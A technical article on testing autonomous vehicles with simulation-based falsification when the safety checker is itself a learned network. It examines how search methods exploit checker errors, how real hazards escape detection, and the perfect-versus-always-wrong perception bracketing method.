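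This similarity between neighbours lets a guided search find errors faster than random sampling does. If errors were unrelated from one scenario to the next, a low score would not help the search find a lower one, and it would lose this advantage. Suppose a false report requires the sun's angle, the car's heading and the wetness of the road each to lie within a particular 5% of its range. Random sampling hits this combination about once in 8,000 runs. If the score already drops a little whenever one of the three is right, a guided search can find the right range for each in turn, taking about 20 runs each and about 60 in total.

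A guided search also finds real hazards faster for the same reason, so it can either raise or lower the share of real violations among the reports. The lowest scores may well come from real violations when the car has severe faults, but when few faults are left, the search may have only the checker's errors to find.

### How each sampler exploits an error

Suppose a car is always safe, but glare makes the checker report a violation whenever the sun's angle is within a band covering 1% of its range. Suppose also that scores fall gradually as the angle approaches this band.

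Uniform random sampling lands in the band once in 100 runs on average. It chooses samples without regard to the error, so the share of runs that produce false reports is an unbiased estimate of how common the error is in the chosen space.

For a single parameter, the Halton sequence begins with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, and its first 127 points are the multiples of 1/128 between 0 and 1. A band 1% wide is wider than the gaps between these points, so the sequence is certain to find the error within 127 runs, whereas 127 random samples would miss it about 28% of the time. The Halton sequence is therefore better at discovering that an error exists, but only one or two of its 127 points fall in the band, so it does not fill the results with copies of the error. With more parameters, the points lie further apart and the sequence can miss a small region.

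Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on the error. It draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from that. If a batch has 1,000 scenarios and the sampler keeps 100, the first batch contains about 10 glare scenarios, and the sampler keeps them all. In the ideal case, the second batch then contains about 100 glare scenarios, which fill all 100 places, and the third contains only glare scenarios. A real hazard in 0.1% of scenarios would also multiply tenfold in the first round, but if its scores were higher than those of the glare scenarios, the sampler would discard it in the second.

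Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score and its uncertainty for each untested scenario, and the sampler next tries a scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. This takes few simulations, so the search may reach the band within a few dozen runs. The model can treat an isolated low score as noise if neighbouring runs contradict it, but glare affects all the neighbouring runs in the same way, so they do not contradict the low score.

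Gradient descent is the most direct method. It needs the network's weights to compute how the output would change with each part of the input. The simulator is usually a black box with no gradient, so the computation runs only through the network. The resulting gradient shows how to lower ρ̂ by changing the network's input, even if ρ stays the same.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, measured how much gradients help. Their tool HyNeA steers a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, until an image classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. For one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, HyNeA needed about 25 evaluations of the classifier per failure, while Mimicry, an evolutionary search without gradients, needed about 2,500. The difference in computing time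 was small, 94 seconds against 109, because each gradient step through the diffusion model is slow. The classifier was the system under test in these experiments, but a checker would be just as vulnerable to this kind of search by anyone with access to its weights.

The choice of sampler also affects how informative a set of counterexamples is. Dreossi and colleagues recommend samplers without feedback for finding diverse examples, and note that samplers with feedback efficiently generate similar ones. Cross-entropy sampling uses feedback, so fifty counterexamples from it may all be instances of the same glare error.

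### Pixels and semantic parameters

A search can also change the image pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has n colour values, and a small change to any of them raises or lowers the network's output by the same amount. If these effects add up and the search picks the direction of every change to lower the output, the total effect is √n times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. This factor is about 1,340 for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, which has 1.8 million colour values, but about 2.4 for six semantic parameters. Real networks are only roughly linear, but this explains how a change too small for a person to see can reverse a verdict.

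When such a search alters the checker's images, the car and the obstacle stay where they were, so the true robustness value does not change. If the run was safe, any violation found this way is spurious. If the search alters the car's images, the car may really crash in the simulation, but the same crash on a road would require a faulty camera or someone tampering with its images.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, argue that semantic search avoids this problem. They used VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The search varied six parameters: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time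 of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

Some failures occurred on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow was in view. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared. Fremont and colleagues conclude that failures like these, unlike pixel-level ones, could easily arise in the real world, and they attribute this to the semantic parameters.

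The conclusion is convincing for TaxiNet, but only partly because of the semantic parameters. The network was in the aircraft rather than the checker, so the aircraft really did leave the centreline. If the same network were the checker for an aircraft that steers perfectly, the afternoon shadow could make it report a deviation that never happened, even though the image would be just as realistic. Semantic search restricts the inputs to scenes that a simulator can render, but the checker can still be wrong about those scenes.

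Spurious counterexamples from a semantic search are worth studying because their conditions, such as "clear sky, 2 p.m.", will recur, and engineers can use them to find and repair weaknesses in the checker. However, a believable image may make an engineer less likely to question the report.

Keeping the scenes realistic also takes work. The TaxiNet team had to allow rain only with suitable cloud types. They also found that the simulator seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so a scenario with rain set to 10% would have looked dry in the image.

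### Generated tests with the wrong label

The best evidence on how often a search produces false failures comes from test generators for image classifiers. A generator starts from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and alters it until the classifier assigns a different label. It then reports a failure, on the assumption that the altered image still shows a 5. But the alterations can turn the 5 into a 6, in which case the classifier may be right and the report spurious.

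Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people check the results of five generators. Each generator produced 100 failures from a handwritten 5, 100 from a photographed house number 5, and 20 from an ImageNet picture of a pizza, except that DeepJanus did not run on ImageNet. Two of 220 crowdsourced assessors judged each image. An image was valid if they could recognize it as something in the classifier's domain, such as any digit for a digit classifier. Riccio and Tonella excluded images on which the two disagreed.

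Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images that were valid, followed by the percentage of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Compressed code of a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
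| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

On average, 4% of the handwritten digits, 19% of the house numbers and about 12% of the ImageNet pictures were invalid. Changed labels were a bigger problem, as only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed a 5. Sinvad's house numbers mostly looked fine, but many had become another digit, such as a clear 1, so only about 8% of the failures it reported among them were real.

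The pixel-based generators mostly kept the label because they changed the image very little. The failures they exposed are real classifier errors, but Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security than to ordinary use, since such noise rarely occurs unless a camera is broken. The study used small, old classifiers and a single starting class per dataset, so its percentages may not hold for other tasks.

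Better image generators have reduced the problem without removing it. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic search with two older kinds of generative model and with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. The search minimized the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, and reported a failure when this difference fell below zero. The study had 364 assessors, again two per image. Summed across all models, datasets and settings, the search reported 1,819 failures, and the assessors confirmed 634 of them (35%) as valid images with the original label. This figure is on the low side because images on which the assessors disagreed count as unconfirmed.

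For the diffusion model alone, the confirmed share was 41%, but it varied widely between tasks. With the larger of two step sizes, the assessors confirmed 63 of 73 failures for pizzas (86%), 46 of 87 for teddy bears (53%) and only 4 of 95 for house numbers (4%). The search found failures sooner with larger steps, and Maryam and colleagues saw no clear sign that larger steps made the images worse overall. For house numbers, though, the confirmed share was higher with smaller steps, at 23%.

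Weissl and colleagues obtained the best of these results on ImageNet classes in general. Their assessors found the original class in 79% of HyNeA's images, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, a genetic search over a diffusion model, and 29% for Mimicry. HyNeA was the most efficient search in the comparison and had the fewest false failures, so efficiency alone does not determine how many a search produces. HyNeA likely produced fewer because it penalizes every departure from the starting image, which makes it less likely to turn one object into another. The evidence is thin, however, because only 20 people gave valid responses, their agreement was only fair, and GIFTbench was represented by four images.

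None of these studies had assessors judge a comparable set of generated images from before the search. The generative model may therefore have caused some of the changed labels, and we can't tell from these studies how many the search added.

### Precision before and after a search

A direct test would measure what share of a learned checker's reported violations are real, first on random scenarios and then on scenarios that a search selects. No published study seems to have done this for falsification with learned predicates, although several come close.

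*RAG-TESTER* (2026) gives a figure only for reported failures. The tool tests language models that look up documents before they answer, and a learned checker decides which answers are failures. Of 382 reported failures, 308 were real, a precision of 80.6%. A majority vote of language models settled all but six of these cases, so the precision figure depends mostly on learned judges.

Sorokin and Friedl (2026) compared a genetic search with random sampling in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, but did not measure precision for either. The systems under test received a rendered picture of a car's interior. In one task they answered fixed questions, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt, and the checker compared the answers with the parameters of the scene. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search raised the share of serious failures from 1.5% to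 15.2%. Since the scene parameters determined the right answers, this increase reflects the model's own mistakes on the rendered scenes.

In the other task, the systems described the scene freely, and the checker measured how similar the description was to a reference sentence, partly with learned measures. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the search raised the failure rate of the same model from 4.0% to 19.3%. The additional failures may be wrong descriptions or correct ones in unexpected words. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, every description failed under both methods, evidently because the checker penalized differences in wording. Sorokin and Friedl also rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car and found that the system's performance on the real and rendered images agreed for 89% of the features. The scenes came from both passing and failing tests of the question task, so this figure measures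 the realism of the rendering and not the precision of the checker.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a procedure that could supply the missing number, the precision after the search. Its falsifier searches a neural network that imitates the system, then reruns each counterexample on the original system. If a counterexample is spurious, the procedure removes that input from the search space and tries again until it finds a real violation or runs out of time or memory. Counting the discarded inputs would give the precision. But removing one input leaves nearby inputs in the search space, so the next counterexample may well be almost the same error.

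The DuckDB experiment in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* is still the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In it, 19 of 20 sampled pairs were correct, but none of the 20 bug reports was. Both samples are small, and the tool selected cases by their outcome instead of optimizing a score. For driving, researchers could easily run such an experiment wherever a simulator records the true state. They could run the same learned checker on a few hundred random scenarios and a few hundred selected by a search, then compare its reports with the simulator's record in both groups.

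## How real hazards escape the search

A campaign that reports no violation may have missed a real hazard. The checker may score a crash as safe, sometimes because its network has the same weakness as the car's. The search may never reach the crash, because the score does not guide it there or because false reports use up its runs. Or the test may use recorded images, in which some crashes cannot develop.

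### Hazards the checker does not detect

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk, and the checker's network returns no pedestrian box in any frame. With a threshold of 0.5, the requirement "there is never a pedestrian in the lane" has a robustness value of +0.5, the highest possible. An uneventful run in which the network gives a bush a pedestrian score of 0.1 has a value of only +0.4, so the search would rank the collision as safer.

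Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how often two vision-language models miss collisions in the CARLA driving simulator. They drew a planned path on the image from the car's front camera and asked each model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision, as it did in 2,489 of the 15,321 test frames. They then calibrated the models with a form of conformal prediction that sets a separate threshold for unsafe frames and gives more weight to similar past scenes.

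| Model | Collisions flagged, uncalibrated | False alarms on safe frames | Collisions flagged, calibrated | False alarms on safe frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 39.1% | 1.9% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The uncalibrated Qwen model missed more than 95% of the collisions, yet its overall accuracy was about 84% because five in six frames were safe. After calibration, it detected most of the collisions, but about three in four of its alarms were false. The models had to predict a collision from one image, which is harder than a falsifier's task of checking a finished trace that includes frames of the collision itself. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

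Judging whole videos is also hard for these models. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), four model families averaged between 49% and 53%, though one of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) found that even models fine-tuned on driving videos had difficulty detecting that a car was taking a turn too fast. Some of their comments on turns mentioned a stop sign that wasn't in the video.

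A checker that uses no neural network can also miss failures if its requirement is too coarse. Robot benchmarks usually check only the final state of a task. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that left a bottle outside a cabinet but passed the check because closing the door pushed the bottle in. The paper's tool uses language models to write a check for every step from the simulator's own functions. It therefore measures the failures that a coarse formula misses, but not those missed by a learned predicate.

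Of 1,050 runs that passed the final-state check, 166 failed the stepwise one. Valle and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and traced most of the stepwise failures to mistakes in the checks or to unstable simulator physics. They reported 48 real failures that the final-state check had missed, but their table lists only 25 disagreements for the tasks concerned. So between 2% and 5% of the passes were really failures, not counting any failures that both checks missed.

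### Errors shared by the car and the checker

If the checker uses the car's own network, it will miss any obstacle the car misses, such as a fallen ladder. Separate networks trained on similar images, as in the earlier braking example, may share only some of their misses.

Suppose each network misses a share p of obstacles, and the correlation between their misses is r. The chance that the checker misses an obstacle that the car has already missed is then

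p + r(1 − p).

Suppose the car's perception network and the checker's network each miss 1% of obstacles. The chance that the checker also misses an obstacle the car has missed is 1% if the misses are independent, 31% if their correlation is 0.3, and 100% if the two networks always miss the same obstacles. The checker detects 99% of all obstacles in each case, so an engineer who wants to know how many collisions it will miss has to test it on obstacles that the car has missed.

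Engineers can introduce a shared error without noticing. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a driving model that puts its decisions into words and, while driving, also produces short factual sentences such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego." It derives these sentences from its own detections and includes only objects that score above 0.3. If a checker relied on these sentences, it would pass a run in which the car drove through a red light that the model had failed to detect. During training, the sentences come from annotated data instead, and a checker could use the same source wherever annotations exist.

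Marques and colleagues note that an ordinary collision check can fail when perception misses a road user, which is one reason they judge the camera image directly. This helps only if the judge's training doesn't have the same gaps as the perception system's. Nobody seems to have published a value of r for a driving system and its checker, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

### Flat scores

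Suppose a parked van hides a child, and the search varies the moment at which the child steps into the road. Unless the child steps out within a narrow window, the car has already passed, the checker's network finds no pedestrian, and the score is +0.5. The score is the same for a near miss as for a child who steps out a minute later, so the search can only sample timings at random. If the dangerous window covers one timing in 1,000, then 500 samples have a 39% chance of finding it. A score based on the distance between car and child would fall as the timing approached the window.

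Joining two requirements with "and" can also flatten the score, because the combined score is the smaller of the two. Suppose a car must stay in its lane and keep its distance, and its lane margin is 0.3 metres in every run. The score stays at 0.3 while the distance margin shrinks from 20 metres to 1, so it can't guide the search toward the collision.

A search guided by a score that combines many kinds of event can miss a particular hazard. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets. The overall score in one of the simulators, HUGSIM, mostly reflects how a car reacts to scripted traffic. Two models both scored 0.46 on it, although one passed 51% of its turns and the other 68%. A search for the lowest HUGSIM score would probably find many conflicts with traffic and few of the failed turns.

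The search variables may also have little connection with the outcome. Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. For most models, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. But the cars corrected most of the initial differences before the junction, and the successful and failed drives usually looked alike until the car was inside it. If a falsifier varied the start, outcomes would therefore change between neighbouring scenarios without a trend for the search to follow.

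Feedback from earlier runs does not always help in practice. One study found that a search using reinforcement learning was better than random testing at finding failures of a driving system, but the replication in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) found no advantage. Flat scores are one possible explanation for such a result.

### False reports that use up the search

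Suppose glare causes a false alarm in 1% of scenarios, and in 0.1% the car really does hit a cyclist hidden from its camera by a bridge pillar. If each test campaign samples scenarios at random and stops at the first report, that report will be the real crash in only 1 of 11 campaigns on average. An engineer would need to run 25 campaigns for a 90% chance of finding the crash.

The falsifier of Dreossi and colleagues stops when it finds a system-level counterexample or runs out of resources. This rule is sensible when the verdict comes from the simulator's record, as it does in their work, but much riskier when it comes from a learned checker.

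Continuing the search helps only if it leaves the region where glare causes false alarms. Excluding every scenario with a low sun would also exclude real hazards in which glare hides a pedestrian from the car's own camera.

Stopping early can also hide failures within a single run. In Odyssey, another of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the six released models never reached 16% to 40% of the turns. In seven out of ten of these cases, the benchmark had already ended the drive because the car left its route, mostly at an earlier junction. A false alarm that ends a simulation at second 3 would similarly hide a collision at second 20.

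### Tests on recorded images

Running a network on recorded images takes less computation than simulating a whole drive, but the network's output has no effect on the next image. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading off by 1° drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres per second. Without correction, it is 1.5 metres off course in less than nine seconds. In a recording, the next image always comes from the original driver's position, so this drift never builds up.

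The best-known comparison of the two methods used steering networks from a 2016 competition, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It first appeared as *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The extended version, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), tested three networks on 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5°. It passed the closed-loop test ("online" in the paper) if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

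| Network | Unsafe in closed loop | Of these, passed offline | Safe in closed loop, failed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

Offline testing thus missed between 53% and 79% of the unsafe runs. In one of them, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, under which offline testing would be good enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted with more than 71% accuracy whether offline and online testing would agree.

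Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute the explanation that offline tests cannot reveal accumulating errors. They object that the original study averaged the error over a whole drive, so long stretches of good steering could hide bad steering in the last few seconds. They also object that the study took the correct steering angles from an autopilot, which had followed a different path and received different images. They retrained two of the networks for a small radio-controlled car and its simulated copy, and caused failures by corrupting the camera images, for example with artificial fog. They measured the error only in the three seconds before each failure, and compared each image with the most similar labelled one. With these changes, the offline test missed few failures, and the errors visibly accumulated in most of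 the sequences that led to a failure.

This replication shows that averaging can conceal errors, but it doesn't show that ordinary recordings can safely replace closed-loop tests. Its images came from the failed drives, so someone had to run the closed-loop test first. Corrupted images may also cause larger steering errors than the gradual drift in the earlier example.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the gap still exists for current models. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded frames, four models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. In closed loop, the same models passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. On one simulator, a model called garage planned paths that strayed more than a metre from the human driver's in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from recorded positions,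 and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached itself. Rotating its plans by a median of 0.7° to correct its heading fixed seven out of ten failed turns, while rotating them in random directions fixed none. Small heading errors were therefore enough to cause many of these failures.

Recorded tests can still help rank models. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight models and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and a closed-loop driving score. They found no significant correlation among seven models for an older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports some agreement for this older measure when the scenes are difficult and varied.

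However, a test that ranks models well may still miss a particular hazard. NAVSIM's collision score for the eight models ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, while their closed-loop scores ranged from 46 to 89. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that recordings also lack other road users' reactions and the effects of the car's controller.

### Why misses are hard to count

Suppose a campaign of 10,000 runs produces 50 reports. A person who spends a minute on each run can review the reports in under an hour, but would need about 166 hours to review the 9,950 passes. The share of hazards that the checker missed is also hard to calculate, because it depends on the total number of hazards, including those nobody has found.

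Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, people scored low, about the same as the best models. Reviewers checking runs that passed need the simulator's record or instrument data or, if neither exists, probably more than one viewing.

### Planting known hazards

Engineers can create runs with known violations and count how many the checker flags. If it flags all of 50 planted collisions, its true miss rate for collisions of this kind is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. If it misses 5 of the 50, the rate lies between about 3% and 22%.

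If engineers cause collisions by disabling the car's brakes, the car will hit ordinary obstacles that both networks detect easily, and the checker will look better than it is. To find errors the two networks share, they have to leave the car intact and plant obstacles that its own network misses.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) offers a useful design for such tests, although it evaluates driving models, not checkers. It pairs each route that contains an unusual situation with an ordinary counterpart to isolate the situation's effect. A driving program with access to the simulator's state can confirm that a new scenario has a safe solution. *Commit2Drive* adds a precaution against bias by giving a vision-language model 300 driving decisions to review, shuffled and unlabeled, half of which were known to be wrong.

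Planted hazards can also test the search. Engineers could make the simulated car ignore cyclists at one sun angle and count how many of 20 independent searches report a resulting crash. For each search that reports none, the simulator's record would show whether the search never produced such a crash or the checker wrongly judged one to be safe. The result applies only to hazards that someone thought to plant.

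### Labelling a random sample of passes

Labeling a random sample of passes can reveal hazards that nobody expected. Suppose engineers label 300 of 10,000 passes and find no violations. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 passes are missed violations. If the campaign had 40 confirmed violations, the checker may have caught anywhere from 29% to 100% of all violations. To lower the limit to 10 missed violations, the engineers would have to label about 2,600 passes and again find none.

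Labelling only the passes with the lowest scores saves work and finds cases in which the checker was slightly wrong about the margin. It misses runs in which the network never detected a pedestrian, because those runs score very high, so part of the sample has to be random. Reviewing only the runs on which two checkers disagree has a similar weakness. Valle and colleagues examined all 263 disagreements between their two checks, but this review could not find failures among the 884 runs that both had passed.

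Reviewing every pass covers only the scenarios that the falsifier simulated. If a flat score keeps the search from reaching a crash, reviewers have no record of it to label. They can measure how often this happens only by planting hazards.

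## Bracketing the network between perfect and always-wrong perception

Many mistakes by a car's perception network never lead to a violation. If the network fails to recognize a stopped van at 200 metres but recognizes it at 100, the car still has time to brake. A search through all possible images would therefore find many misclassifications that don't matter. Dreossi and colleagues' compositional falsification first uses simulations without images to find situations where a mistake could matter, then searches only those situations for misclassified images. The counterexamples are not spurious, because the network is part of the car rather than the checker.

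### The algorithm

The method separates the physical part of a scenario, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, from the images the camera would take.

1. The tool replaces the classifier with a perfect one, simulates the car in many physical situations, and collects those in which it meets the requirement. This set is U⁺.
2. It does the same with a classifier that is always wrong, which gives a second set, U⁻.
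3. It removes U⁻ from U⁺. The remaining situations form the region of uncertainty, in which the car is safe with perfect perception and unsafe with always-wrong perception.
4. It generates images for situations in this region and runs the real classifier on them to find misclassifications.
5. It puts the real classifier back into the car and simulates the closed loop from each situation that has a misclassified image. A run that violates the requirement is a counterexample. If there is none, the tool updates the region and repeats the search until it runs out of resources.

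The first two steps need no images, because the simulator tracks whether there is an obstacle and can supply the right or wrong answer directly. The fourth step needs no simulation of the car. Only the last step needs both images and simulation, and few candidates are left by then.

Situations outside U⁺ violate the requirement even with a perfect classifier. The algorithm also reports these, but retraining the network would not help, because either the controller is at fault or no safe outcome was possible. Situations in both sets are safe whether the classifier is always right or always wrong, and the method does not search them for misclassified images. Both sets come from sampling, so their boundaries are approximate.

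### The emergency-braking case

In the main experiment, a car approaches a stationary vehicle from an initial distance of 0 to 60 metres, at an initial speed of 0 to 40 mph. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, only the camera and its classifier can alert the braking system, which then switches to a warning mode. The requirement is again G(dist(t) > 0). The classifier plays no role below 30 metres, which rules out half of the speed-distance plane. Comparing the perfect and always-wrong classifiers narrows down the other half.

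Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road to find misclassifications. Each picture was defined by three numbers between 0 and 1, which set the car's sideways position, its distance in units of 200 metres, and the brightness. They ran 1,000 pictures through each of two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and interpolated between the answers to map likely errors. On 300 random test pictures, the map differed from AlexNet's results in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3's in 17.3%. The map showed that AlexNet tended to miss a car near the middle of the road when the brightness was 0.2. The researchers combined such pictures with starting points from the region of uncertainty and simulated the complete car.

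| Initial speed and distance | Picture | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Obstacle in the middle | −24.60 | Counterexample |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Obstacle in the middle | −23.86 | Counterexample |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Obstacle in the middle | −24.38 | Counterexample |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Misclassified candidate | 9.93 | Rejected |
| 24 mph, 35 m | Misclassified candidate | 7.40 | Rejected |
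| 25 mph, 45 m | Misclassified candidate | 7.67 | Rejected |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Obstacle moved to the right | 9.09 | Safe |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Obstacle moved to the left | 12.41 | Safe |

A value of −24.60 means the simulated car ended up 24.6 metres past the obstacle's position, because nothing in the model stops it on contact. The number therefore doesn't measure how hard the car hit the obstacle.

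The rejected candidates show why the last step is necessary. In each, the car stopped with at least 7 metres to spare even though the classifier had misclassified a picture. This is probably because the real classifier was wrong for only part of the approach, whereas the always-wrong classifier is wrong throughout.

The last two rows work as a controlled experiment. The motion in this model depends on speed and distance, so moving the obstacle sideways changes only the picture, and any difference in the value must come from the classifier. When the obstacle at 45 metres moved from the middle to the right, AlexNet recognized it, and the value rose from −23.86 to 9.09.

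For Inception-v3, the map contained an isolated error at a distance of 4.88 metres. The error did not change the results from those with a perfect classifier, because the braking system ignores the classifier at that distance. From 4.88 metres, the car hit the obstacle at every initial speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the classifier's output.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which measures how much a perception error harms the car's plan, reports a similar effect. In its simulation of a car that travels at 14 metres per second and brakes gently, missing an obstacle at 30 metres was worse than missing one at 20 or 25, where the car would have crashed anyway.

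AlexNet dates from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015, and both label a whole image without locating the objects in it. The experiment is therefore a historical demonstration of the method, and its error maps are of little use for judging current detectors. The extended version of the paper adds an experiment with a second car in Udacity's simulator, using a small network trained to recognize cows. Most of the misclassified images led to a collision. This experiment does not test the bracket because it used only the real network, without the two extremes.

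### Whether "always wrong" is the worst case

The method ignores every situation that is safe with an always-wrong classifier. This is justified if an additional error can never make a run safer. Let E be the set of frames in which the classifier is wrong and ρ(E) the resulting robustness value. If ρ(E) ≥ ρ(E′) whenever E′ contains all the frames in E, then no pattern of errors gives a lower robustness value than errors in every frame. The braking case probably meets this condition, since missing the obstacle in one more picture can only delay the warning. If the condition fails, we learn little from the two extremes, because they are only two of the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible patterns of right and wrong answers in a run of 300 frames.

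Here is a small invented system that is safe at both extremes and unsafe between them. A car travels at 10 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle, which first comes into the camera's range at 40 metres. The camera takes ten frames per second, so the car moves one metre per frame. Once the car starts braking, it continues until it stops, which takes 10 metres. Its software follows three rules:

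- The first detection opens an unconfirmed track, and three detections in a row confirm it. The car then brakes.
- A missed frame resets the count to zero, and two missed frames in a row delete the track.
- If the radar measures a gap of 15 metres or less and there is no track, the car brakes. If there is an unconfirmed track, it waits for the camera to confirm the obstacle, to avoid braking for a false alarm.

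| Frames in which the camera detects the obstacle | Braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | Starts at 38 m, after three detections | 28 m |
| None | Starts at 15 m, because of the radar | 5 m |
| Every second frame | Never starts | 0 m, a collision at full speed |

With alternating detections, the count never gets past one, so the tracker never confirms the obstacle. It never deletes the track either, so the radar rule never applies. The car crashes with a classifier that is right half the time, although it would have stopped with one that was always wrong. Random errors would not reliably expose the fault, because the car would crash in only about 1.8% of runs if the camera missed each frame independently with probability one half.

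Real software contains similar rules. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video, describes how a tracker can delete a confirmed object after one missed frame. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker treats it as tentative and may need several detections before reporting it. *Albireo* avoids this by keeping a confirmed object through up to two consecutive misses. This would not help the car in the example, because its tracker never confirms the obstacle.

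The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the pedestrian's label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and after each switch the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When the software finally recognized an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a precaution that Uber had added because of false alarms.

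The crash does not prove that changing labels were worse than a constant wrong label would have been. Even while the label stayed "vehicle", the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

Other results support the assumption behind the bracket. In a braking scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The same fourteen misses spread over every second frame would not make the tracker lose the car. In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on how long the gaps between detections lasted than on how often the car detected the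 vehicle ahead. When long gaps do the most harm, missing every frame is the worst case. Intermittent errors are worse only if some rule treats an intermittently detected object differently from an absent one, so engineers should check for such rules before relying on the two extremes.

Comparing the two sets provides a partial check without further simulation. If U⁻ contains a situation that is not in U⁺, the car is safer in that situation with an always-wrong classifier than with a perfect one, so errors can help and the condition is false. This check doesn't detect the problem in the invented system, which is safe with both classifiers. A more direct check is to simulate some error patterns between these extremes, such as alternating frames, bursts of different lengths, or patterns drawn from a perception error model.

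In falsification, a false assumption makes the search miss some counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues also suggest using the framework for verification, by proving the car safe in the two abstract versions and covering the region of uncertainty systematically. A false assumption would be much more serious in verification, because it could lead to a proof that an unsafe car is safe.

### More labels, distances and several objects

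A classifier with two labels can be wrong in only one way in each frame, but one with more labels can be wrong in several, so "always wrong" no longer describes a single classifier. The Tempe software was always wrong about the pedestrian's label, but its prediction depended on which wrong label it assigned and whether the label had just changed. To cover such cases, the second step of the algorithm would have to try each wrong label and some of the switches between them.

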